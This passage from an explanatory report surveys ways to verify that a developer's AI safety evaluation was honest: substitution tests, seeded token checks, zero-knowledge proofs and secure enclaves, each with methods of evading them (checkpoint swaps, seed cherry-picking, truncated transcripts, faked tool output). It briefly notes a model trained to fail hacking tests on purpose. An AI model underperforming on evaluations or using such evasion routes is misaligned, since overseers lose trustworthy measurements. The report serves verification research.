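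Some undetected changes may not matter for an evaluation, because a developer gains nothing by secretly testing a model that gets the same score. Cai and colleagues also ran ordinary benchmarks on 8-bit models, and most scores hardly changed. Llama 3 70B, for example, went from 78.2% to 77.8% on a broad test of knowledge.

How much partial substitution matters depends on who runs the test. If an outside evaluator sends the 200 exercises, the developer doesn't know in advance which ones the model will solve. To lower the expected score from 31 to 19, it would have to divert about 63% of the attempts to a checkpoint that would score 12, and a swap that large is fairly easy to detect. If the developer's own staff run the test, they can see which attempts succeeded and need to replace only 12 transcripts, or 6% of the total. None of these tests can reliably detect that small a share with 200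 answers.

False alarms are as serious a problem, because an accusation of cheating can damage an honest company. Different companies run the same model with different software, and Cai and colleagues point out that this alone can produce large MMD distances. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test flagged one company's Mistral model in every trial because its API left out the space at the start of each answer. When they put the space back, the flag rate fell to 21%.

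Honest companies also choose their own temperature (how random the choice of tokens is), rules for excluding unlikely tokens, and default instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, calibrated the older tests to tolerate all these choices. With 200 requests and short answers, both the MMD test and the rank-based test then had zero power against a provider that replaced 10% of its answers. The researchers had to adapt both tests and were promoting their own method, but a separate check with sampling closer to the original MMD design also found zero power.

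Their method assumes an honest provider's temperature setting shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model adds individual answers that look out of place. It first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still very unlikely to come from the claimed model. On 26 real endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions.

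The worst result was for the kind of swap that matters most here. When the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, hosted by its developer, and the requests looked like an ordinary user's, *API-TAIL* never detected it at 10% and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. It detected the same old release from another host 69% of the time at 10%. An outsider could hardly know beforehand which case applied.

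### Why the same model gives different tokens

A more direct check would be to run the prompt again and compare the answers word for word. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so two runs should be identical. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts and two small models, and the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the copies the researchers ran themselves.

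The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result, and a model does an enormous number of additions for every token.

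The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other customers' requests the chip is handling. Some models also send each token through only a few of their specialised parts, and other people's requests can affect which parts handle it. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then builds on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers.

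### Checking each token with a shared seed

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", allows for these rounding differences and removes most of the other randomness. Software draws tokens "at random" by using a sequence of numbers calculated from a starting value, the seed, so anyone who has the seed can recreate the sequence.

In the common method that Karvonen and colleagues studied, the model gives every possible token a score, the software adds random noise multiplied by the temperature, and the token with the highest total wins. The checker runs the prompt and the provider's finished answer through a trusted copy, recreates the noise from the seed, and works out which token should have won at each position. The mismatch at one position is:

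δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*])

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the noise and T is the temperature. The token the checker expected is t̂, and the one in the provider's answer is t*. If they are the same, δ is zero.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the trusted copy gives "scan" a score of 5.0 and "login" a score of 4.8. The noise adds 0.1 to "scan" and 0.5 to "login", so "login" should be chosen, with a total of 5.3 against 5.1. If the transcript has "scan" instead, the mismatch is 0.2, which rounding could explain. If it has "sleep", with a total of 1.3, the mismatch is 4.0, which is very unlikely to come from rounding. The checker always continues from the provider's text, so one changed token doesn't invalidate the comparison for the rest of the answer.

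With an honest provider, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The checker averages the mismatches over many tokens, capping extreme values, and compares the average with the range found on honest machines. With 300 tokens, a batch from a 4-bit model scored higher than an honest batch more than 99.9% of the time. Using 8-bit numbers only for the model's working memory is a subtler change, and detecting it took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, which the transcript of a single hacking attempt can easily contain.

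The results were weaker when the checker had to allow for several types of chip. For one of the three models, the standard version of the test then failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It did detect the difference when the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider.

DiFR could expose a failed break-in that staff faked with a weaker model, which random sampling of transcripts can't do. A checker with the right weights and the seed would probably see that the model supposedly tested had not chosen those tokens. Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on chat answers of up to 512 tokens, so it would still need a trial on long runs with tools.

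A shared seed doesn't prevent selective reporting. If the staff choose the seeds, they can repeat an exercise with new ones until the model fails, and every token of the failed run will pass the check. The specification would have to fix the seeds in advance, for instance by deriving them from a public randomness beacon like the one in NoCherry.

Karvonen and colleagues also built a version that compares compressed records of the model's internal activations. It needs no shared seed and detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens. However, it shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A developer could write any transcript, run it through the right model and hand over matching activations. The slower check on the tokens is therefore more useful for an evaluation.

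The token check requires disclosing the weights, the seed, the exact procedure for choosing tokens, the temperature and other settings, and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions and formatting. For open models, much of this is already public. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, lets users set the seed, and its code for choosing tokens is public.

At temperature zero, sampling has no randomness to recreate, so anyone can check an open model without a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B this way, using 2,000 prompts for each. Groq's answers were close to the original model's, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. However, a dishonest company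 could run the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

### Closed models

All these tests need a trusted reference. For an open model, an outsider can download one. For a closed model, only the developer has the weights, and a reference it supplied wouldn't settle doubts about its own test. Outsiders therefore can't use DiFR or the rank-based test on a closed model, since both require running the model. The MMD test needs only the model's answers, which can come from any source the outsider trusts.

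*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three services that resell closed models without permission, comparing them with the developers' official APIs. At 11 of 24 endpoints, a fingerprinting tool that identifies models by their answers to chosen questions indicated a different model from the one advertised. The MMD test gave broadly similar results, but they could depend on the questions used, as when one reseller's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on mathematics problems but failed on science questions.

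Zhang and colleagues also ran the MMD test on endpoints they had set up themselves. The test wrongly flagged 4.7% of the endpoints that served the stated model and missed 18.7% of the substitutions, so a pass is weak evidence that an endpoint serves the right model. The audit also showed how a wrong model can distort a safety test. In one attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the official model scored 0.90 for harmful answers, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67, so a researcher who tested only a reseller's version would have underestimated the danger.

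In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026), Miao, Huang and colleagues describe a cheaper method, in which an auditor asks a model to make simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour, and counts how often it gives each answer. These frequencies are stable for each model and differ between models. The auditor collects 1,000 answers to each of five questions from a trusted endpoint, then compares them with 50 answers to each from the suspected service. The researchers tested this on every pairing of 16 models, including closed ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. For the four models they studied most closely, the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit of 250 requests cost less than five cents.

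An outside evaluator could use the same method to check whether a company released the model it had provided for testing. The evaluator would collect and store the 5,000 reference answers during the test, mixed in with the real exercises. After the release, anyone with the stored answers could send the 250 requests to the public service from an ordinary customer account. Gao and colleagues suggested a similar use of the MMD test, with a service's earlier answers as the reference for its later ones.

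This is probably the best identity check now available to outsiders for a closed model, but it has several weaknesses:

- **Changed settings.** In Miao and colleagues' experiments, some changes that the researchers classed as minor often made the same model fail. This class included neutral system prompts, small changes of temperature and much shorter limits on answer length. Companies often adjust such things at release, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions and not proof of a swap.
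- **Different variants.** Evaluators often test dangerous abilities on a helpful-only variant, which is supposed to answer differently from the public one. A mismatch between them means nothing, and the evaluator has to trust the developer that both came from the same checkpoint.
- **Evasion.** A developer could recognise the questions and send them to another model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one.
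- **Timing.** The public service exists only after the release, so the comparison comes too late for the decision that the evaluation was meant to inform.

When a model uses tools in a test, its actions may be better evidence of its identity than its wording. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools that models choose in set situations, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of checkpoints in its experiments. It also warns that text-based checks can wrongly flag an honest provider.

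The evaluator's comparison doesn't cover tests that the developer runs itself. The specification could require the developer's staff to ask the tested model the five simple questions and publish the answers, which outsiders could compare with the public service's answers. But the staff could take those answers from the released model and run the hacking exercises on the older checkpoint. Outsiders could instead repeat the exercises on the public service and compare the transcripts, but they would need the tasks and the harness, and the public model might refuse to attempt the break-ins.

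To show that a particular closed model produced the 200 transcripts, someone other than the developer must have the weights and run a check like DiFR. Otherwise, the developer must supply evidence that can be checked without a trusted copy of the model, such as a cryptographic proof or a record signed by the hardware.

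## Cryptographic prototypes: proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof is a file that shows someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the secret inputs. In an AI evaluation, the main secret input is the model's weights. The developer would publish its score with a proof, and anyone could check that a model with a particular fingerprint gave the answers behind the score. The checker would not need the weights or a trusted copy of the model.

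### How a proof of inference works

Inference means running a trained model on an input. To prove that an inference was done correctly, the developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. This is the same kind of fingerprint that can fix a specification in advance.

The developer then rewrites the model as a long list of equations, called constraints, which all hold only if every step of the arithmetic is right. Proof systems usually work with whole numbers, so the developer must round the weights and intermediate results to integers. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, which converts easily into equations. Some other functions don't reduce to simple arithmetic, so the developer puts their values in a table and proves that each result came from the table.

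Checking the equations one by one would take as much work as running the model, and it would expose the weights. Proof systems instead use random numbers to check many equations at once. Suppose a tiny layer of a model takes the inputs 2 and 3 and computes two outputs with the weights 1, 5, 4 and 2:

2 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 17

2 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 14

A checker can pick a random number z, multiply the second equation by it and add the two together:

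2(1 + 4z) + 3(5 + 2z) = 17 + 14z

If z is 10, both sides come to 157. If the developer had claimed outputs of 17 and 15, the right side would be 167 and the check would fail. False outputs of 7 and 15 would pass only when z is 10. The developer has to commit to the outputs before learning z, so it would need a lucky guess to cheat. Higher powers of z extend the method to layers with thousands of outputs. Real systems choose z from more than 10³⁷ possible values, so relying on a lucky guess is not realistic.

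In practice, the software calculates z from a hash of everything the developer has committed to so far, so no checker has to be present to pick it and the developer can't choose a convenient value. To keep the weights secret, the software mixes random numbers into the commitments, which hides the values but leaves the equations checkable.

Each proof links the fingerprint of the weights, one question and the model's answer. A further proof can then show that all these proofs are valid and have the same fingerprint, and how many of the answers match an answer key. The developer would publish only the fingerprint, the number of correct answers and this last proof.

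### The first scheme for whole evaluations

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, presented the first end-to-end version of this scheme in February 2024. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and needs no exchange of messages with the checker. The researchers used ezkl, an open toolkit that converts models from a common file format into constraints, and tried it on several kinds of model:

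| Model | Data | Parameters | Time to make one proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | A small dataset | 80 | 2.9 s | 0.02 s |
| Simple neural network | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s |
| Small image classifier | MNIST | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s |
| Image generator (decoder only) | CelebA (faces) | 1.1 million | 142 s | 0.42 s |
| nanoGPT (language model) | A sample of HumanEval (programming tasks) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s |

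A language model needed a separate proof for every token it generated. For nanoGPT, a miniature of the GPT-2 design that is far too small to be dangerous, each proof took 46 minutes and required a 219 GB file. At that rate, proving the results of a test of 500 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take about 16 days.

South and colleagues describe two main ways to package the results. The developer can release every proof along with the model's answers, which lets outsiders run other analyses, such as checking whether a face-recognition system does worse on some groups of people. But competitors could use the answers to train a copy of the model. The developer can instead prove only the overall score, which hides the answers but takes more computing and rules out further analysis.

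The scheme also lets customers check the model's identity later. A customer who doubts that an answer from the public service came from the tested model can challenge the developer to prove that the weights with the published fingerprint give that answer to that question. South and colleagues want to prevent a company from reporting the results of a safe model and then serving a different one that performs better, a fraud they compare to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

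A successful challenge shows only that the developer has a model that can give this answer, not that this model served the customer. But customers who choose their challenges at random will probably catch a developer that often uses another model. If the developer used another model for 10% of requests, 30 random challenges would catch it about 96% of the time, assuming the two models gave different answers.

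The fingerprint published with the score serves as the trusted reference that statistical tests usually lack for a closed model.

### Cost and scale since 2024

Later systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) timed zkLLM, a 2024 system built for language models, on the open model Llama-2-7B. On one consumer graphics card, a proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. zkLLM's developers report a proof size of 183 kB. The proof took a seventh as long as the one for the nanoGPT model, though on different hardware, and Llama-2-7B is about 28,000 times larger.

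At one such proof per question, a 500-question test would take 500 × 388.3 seconds, or about 54 hours. The proofs would total 92 MB, and an outsider could check them all in about 20 minutes. That is slow, but a developer could still do this for a safety test that it runs once per model.

Some papers describe proofs for larger models than their experiments covered. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, Yunxiao Wang (2025) converted DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, into an integer version suitable for proofs, then timed separate components on a 24-token input. Proving a single matrix multiplication took 204,138 seconds, or about 57 hours. Around 95% of that time went on the weights, and Wang's method can reuse that part, so proving the same multiplication for a new input would take about two and a half hours. Proving the softmax step took 11 hours. The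 paper gives no time for the whole model, which repeats steps like these in every layer. Wang expects a version for graphics processors (GPUs) to be several orders of magnitude faster, but had not built one.

Zhaohui Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, proves each layer separately and links the proofs with commitments, so that the output of one layer has to match the input of the next. Many machines can then work in parallel. The main measurements come from one ordinary processor and very narrow models, where width is the number of values a model carries for each token:

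- At width 128, proving a full layer took 94 seconds.
- At width 256, proving the attention part alone took 184 seconds, and a full layer needed more than the machine's 64 GB of memory.
- At width 768, the size of the smallest GPT-2, Wang measured only one component. The figures of 68 seconds per layer and 14 minutes for all 12 layers are projections that assume a GPU.

In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) still called zero-knowledge proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters and recommended secure enclaves as the practical alternative, but this assessment was out of date by November.

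Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Even if each question and its answer together ran to 4,096 tokens, the 500-question test would take about 13 hours and cost $32. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, the point where the model stopped, and any random choices, which must follow from an agreed seed. Sable is meant for open models because its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights.

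FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, does hide the weights. Solberg reports that it proves passages of 1,024 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, at about 111 tokens per second on one data-centre GPU. At that rate, 500 passages would take about 77 minutes. By default, each proof checks only the token that follows the passage, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. An optional setting checks every token of a longer reply, but less strictly. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and it accepts a truncated reply as a complete one. In the hacking test, staff could exploit this by deleting the end of a transcript, where the model finds the hidden string.

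*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a production system takes to process the same text. That would be too slow for every customer request but probably acceptable for an occasional evaluation.

Song's more serious objection is that these systems prove the calculations of an integer version of the model, while customers use the original, which calculates with floating-point numbers. The two can give different answers. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely token 86.3% of the time. The differences seem to matter less for overall scores. Integer versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. A developer could run the whole evaluation on the integer version and prove the resulting score. That score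 would be good evidence about the original unless it was very close to the threshold.

### Why agent runs are harder

In a multiple-choice test, the model reads a question and gives an answer, but in a hacking exercise it may issue hundreds of commands and read the output of each, and the transcript can run to more than 100,000 tokens. The computation needed for a proof grows faster than the length of the transcript because of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with all the earlier ones.

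Sable's longest measured proof covered 16,384 tokens and took 398 seconds, with attention accounting for about half of the work. If proving time kept growing in the same way, a transcript ten times as long would take about six hours. All 200 transcripts would take about seven weeks on one GPU, or less on several, and cost roughly $3,000. These figures are extrapolations, and the prover might run out of memory on transcripts that long. A frontier model would cost more than one with 32 billion parameters. Still, cost alone no longer seems to rule out proofs of agent runs.

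The part of the run that happens outside the model is a bigger problem. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proof systems cover only the model's computation for a single inference, so a dishonest provider could invent the tools' output. In the hacking test, staff could set up the practice computers to answer every command with "connection refused". The model would fail all 200 exercises, and every proof would be valid because the model did respond that way to those messages. Song's system has the same gap, and the paper lists the truth of external tool outputs among the things it does not try to guarantee.

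Outsiders could check some of this in other ways. If the developer published the harness and the transcripts, anyone could replay the harness and confirm that each prompt followed from the earlier commands and replies. An independent organisation could run the practice computers and sign everything those computers sent. But outsiders would then have to trust that organisation, and the developer would have to connect an unreleased model to someone else's systems.

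### Checking random parts of the computation

Anchuri and colleagues timed zkLLM in order to compare it with a much cheaper method of their own. It relies on the fact that a neural network calculates each internal value, or activation, from values in the layer before:

aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the activation being calculated, aᵢ are the activations that feed into it, wᵢⱼ are the weights on those connections, and φ is a fixed function. The method works as follows:

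1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. For each question, it runs the model and commits to all the activations. The commitment is a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets the developer reveal any single value later and show that it hasn't changed.
3. The checker picks a random value in the output layer, then a random one of the values that feed into it, and continues back to the input.
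4. The developer reveals the activations and weights needed for each step of this path, and the checker repeats the arithmetic.

For Llama-2-7B, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. Checking took 12 milliseconds. The proof was larger, at about 3.4 MB, so 500 proofs would occupy 1.7 GB.

The method gives less certainty than a full proof because it checks only a tiny part of the computation. There is fairly good evidence that it can catch a different model. Anchuri and colleagues compared the basic version of Llama-2-7B with its chat-tuned version on 25 pieces of text and found measurable differences along the paths they tested. They also tried to forge activations that would make a wrong answer look right. In about 3.5 million path checks on one such attack, none of the forgeries came close to passing.

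These experiments don't rule out a cleverer forgery. If a cheater alters one value in a layer that is N values wide, a single random path has only a 1/N chance of reaching it. Llama-2-7B has layers 4,096 values wide, so an outsider would need about 12,300 independent paths for a 95% chance of finding one altered value. At 3.4 MB each, the proofs for one answer could take up 42 GB. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem.

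Each check also reveals some of the model's actual weights and activations. This doesn't matter for an open model, but a company with a closed one would be unlikely to accept it. Anchuri and colleagues suggest adding zero-knowledge techniques later, which would make the method slower.

Other researchers have combined random checks with cryptographic proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested proofs of sampled layers on models up to Llama-2-70B, although the result for that model comes from a single run. FlashProve-Next, which Song designed to keep the weights secret, proves random blocks of the floating-point computation used to serve customers. Its complete proofs so far are for small models, and one for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

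Song reports that, at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass the random checks. Reducing this tolerance to 10% would take about 6.6 times as much proving work. Customers who worry about receiving a cheaper model may find the default acceptable, because a provider saves little by changing a few tokens. An evaluator needs a stricter check, because changing one command in the hacking test could turn a successful break-in into a failure.

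### What a valid proof establishes

If the cryptography is sound and the software has no serious errors, a valid full proof establishes that the weights with the published fingerprint give these outputs for these inputs under the stated integer arithmetic. According to Solberg, Anthropic has computer-checked proofs of FlashProve's protocol but has only tested the program that carries it out. Some systems add another assumption. The ezkl toolkit depends on public numbers that many contributors generated from secret ones, and at least one contributor must have deleted their secret.

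A proof can prevent some of the selective reporting described earlier. If the specification fixes the weights, the prompts and the random seeds, the model can give only one answer to each question, so staff who repeated the test four times would get the same score every time. But a proof doesn't stop them from running the test privately before they commit to the specification.

The proof doesn't show that the committed weights are the ones in use. Challenges can test this after release, but only if the developer evaluated the version it serves. A helpful-only variant has a completely different fingerprint from the public model, so challenges can't link the two.

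The proof may also leave out scoring. Proving that an answer matches a key is easy. In HumanEval, however, the model writes a program and the scorer runs it. South and colleagues say that keeping the program secret would require a proof that it ran correctly, which is much harder. If another AI model grades the answers, the developer would also have to prove that this model ran correctly.

Proofs also do little to protect an evaluator's secret questions, because the developer still has to run the model on them. NanoZK, for example, can hide the prompt from outside checkers but not from the company running the model. The same limit applies to South and colleagues' suggestion that a regulator could keep a private benchmark and publish only its hash.

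A proof also can't show that the test was a good one. South and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model to do well on a particular benchmark and then serve that same model to customers. The proofs would be valid, and the developer would pass every later challenge. The same applies to a model trained to fail the hacking exercises.

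## Hardware prototypes: running the test where neither side can interfere

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is an isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Running the test in an enclave can keep both the evaluator's questions and the model's weights secret, whereas with a zero-knowledge proof the developer still sees the questions. The enclave can run the model without converting it to integers, and can run the scoring program as well. But outsiders have to trust the hardware.

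### How attestation works

The manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from it. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, which lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory, so a data-centre employee who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. The system also computes a hash, called a measurement, of each software layer, from the firmware to the application, before that layer runs.

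To find out what the enclave is running, an outsider sends it a random number. The chip returns an attestation, a signed statement containing the measurements and that number. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the outsider then checks that the signature leads back to the chip's maker, that the random number matches the one sent (otherwise the statement could be an old one), and that the measurements match the agreed software. The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave has just created, which the outsider can use to send files that only this enclave can open.

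### An audit inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, turned these functions into a complete procedure for testing a model:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions. The developer doesn't see either.
2. If the model is too large for the test enclave, the developer first loads it into a separate enclave that compresses it. This enclave signs the fingerprints of both versions, which shows that one came from the other.
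3. A fresh enclave starts from a public software image and issues an attestation with a new public key. The developer and the auditor each check it.
4. The developer uploads the model in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the code and the questions.
5. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither side's code can tamper with the rest of the enclave. The test produces one overall score.
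6. The enclave signs a statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions. It publishes the statement in a public log and shuts down.
7. Later, the developer loads its model into another enclave to serve customers. This enclave compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the log and shuts down if they differ. A customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

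The last step gives stronger evidence of model identity than the challenges South and colleagues proposed for zero-knowledge proofs, because customers learn that the audited model gave the answer they received. But this works only if the developer serves customers from enclaves and the customers' software checks the attestations. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that an attestation covers a single enclave, and the same machine could run a second enclave with a different model.

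The procedure also makes it harder for the developer to rehearse in private. The developer doesn't have the questions, so it can't run the test until the auditor loads them. Its staff would need the auditor's help to run the hacking test four times and publish the lowest score.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the preparation step could cover further training as well as compression, but they did not build this. An enclave could then certify that the developer made the public model and the helpful-only variant from the same checkpoint, even though their fingerprints differ.

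One drawback is that the enclave releases only a single score. If a network fault had spoiled 25 of the hacking exercises, the log would still record 12 out of 200 as a genuine result, and no outsider could open the transcripts to find the fault. An enclave could release the transcripts too, but that would reveal more about the model and the questions.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using ordinary processors instead of GPUs. They tested a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge (MMLU), summaries of articles, and toxic requests. They then repeated the tests without an enclave:

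| Set-up | Model | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 4-bit | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, 4 cores | 4-bit | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary processor, 8 cores | 4-bit | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU | 16-bit | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper reports that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but this figure matches the cost of the ordinary four-core processor, which is $2.61 compared with $0.12 for the GPU. At the same prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

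Most of that difference comes from the lack of a GPU. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10% slower than the ordinary processor, and it cost 2.2 times as much mainly because it needed a larger machine. The GPU was about 100 times faster than either. If every token took as long as in the prototype, 200 hacking transcripts of 100,000 tokens each would take one enclave about four months.

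Compression could also affect the result. The 4-bit model in the enclave scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit model on the GPU, although the two also differed in how much text they could process at once. The enclave can certify that the compressed model came from the original, but the score applies only to the compressed model. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer could benefit from testing the weaker copy.

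### Enclaves on GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected a production version using GPUs with built-in enclave support could reduce the overhead to about five times. Later measurements of the overhead are mostly much lower. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026), Verma and Drean, who work at Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services, tested several models on two generations of Nvidia chips, usually with one run for each setting. On the newer chips, the enclave increased the time per token by anywhere from about 1% to more than 100%.

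The overhead varies so much because calculations inside the GPU run at full speed, while everything that passes between the GPU and the main processor must be encrypted. The main processor may send hundreds of instructions for each token. On the newer chips, sending one took 26 microseconds with the enclave and 7.4 without. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the sequence of instructions once and replaying it with a single command. The lowest overhead came from software that Nvidia had adapted for enclaves, and the highest from unadapted software handling few requests at a time. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source system for serving models from enclaves, adds a further single-digit percentage of overhead for its own checks.

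Enclaves can also hold much larger models than before. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, across eight of Nvidia's H200 GPUs. Tinfoil supplied the enclaves and describes the test in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026). In ordinary use, the model ran 6.7% slower inside the enclave.

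Pour Demain mainly wanted to let an auditor examine the model's activations, which may reveal things that its answers don't, while the weights stay in the enclave. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, had already looked at how to secure this kind of access. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes an architecture in which a standard interface lets the auditor take measurements inside the model without seeing the weights, and a controlled exit limits how much information leaves the enclave. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production, but the measuring interface still needs building and testing.

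Pour Demain tested part of this using vllm-lens, a tool from UK AISI that copies out a model's activations as each layer runs. With the tool attached, the enclave made GLM-5.1 33.4% slower. McCann-Sayles and Verma give a range of 33–38%, but the higher figure appears to come from another model. The overhead is larger than in ordinary use because the tool can't work with replayed instructions, so the main processor has to send each one separately.

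These percentages compare the same software with and without an enclave, so they leave out the slowdown from recording. In McCann-Sayles and Verma's published timings, recording alone made a model about 3.5 times slower. Recording inside an enclave made it nearly five times slower than in normal use, which is probably acceptable for an occasional evaluation.

The test shows that an enclave can hold a very large model and let an auditor look inside the model. It doesn't show that a company would accept this for a closed model, because GLM-5.1's weights are public. The protection is also incomplete because, according to Verma and Drean, the H200 chips don't encrypt data passing between GPUs, although Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do.

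### Trials between organisations

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has run trials in which two organisations bring their own material to the same enclave. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) says these organisations face a "mutual privacy problem", in which each needs information that the other wants to keep private.

The first trial took place in 2024 with Anthropic and UK AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the two organisations used public stand-ins for their secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old open model, and UK AISI supplied five rows from a public biology dataset. A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of both, and each organisation reviewed and approved the code before the enclave ran it.

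The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The rest was spent writing the test and getting it approved. A model with private code would presumably take much longer to review. The trial also left GPT-2's design visible to the outside researcher, which a company with a closed model might not allow.

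*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with unpublished prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

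The hardest part was Google's private code for running the model. The evaluators could not read it, so they needed another reason to believe it wouldn't copy their questions and send them out. OpenMined's solution lets private code use only an approved list of basic functions, such as adding two tables of numbers, none of which can send data. But Gemini used Google's own versions of some functions, and replacing them all would have taken too much work. Some of the code therefore went unchecked, and AVERI accepted this.

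Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, also disclose that Google's own services signed and verified the attestations. They argue that enclaves can be trusted because the company running the computers would have to collude with the chip maker to cheat. In this trial, Google both ran the computers and owned the model, so an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would have had less protection than the general argument suggests.

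The trial mainly tested secrecy, and the paper reports no scores. AVERI's staff judged the responses, so the enclave could not have certified a score. The paper also describes no step that links the weights in the enclave to the model Google's customers use. Attestable Audits includes both score certification and a link to the deployed model, but Schnabl and colleagues tested their system only on a small open model. Combining the two approaches would be an obvious next step.

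### Attacks on the hardware

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that chip makers' security guarantees for enclaves explicitly exclude physical attacks and attacks by the manufacturer or anyone in its supply chain. ANSSI also considers enclaves too weak to stop a targeted attack by a hostile administrator. As of October 2025, none of the main platforms had been through Common Criteria, the standard international security certification.

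These limits matter in an evaluation because the developer may own the servers. The developer would then be the potential attacker, with physical access to the chips and plenty of time. Outsiders would be safer if the enclave were in the data centre of a company with no stake in the result.

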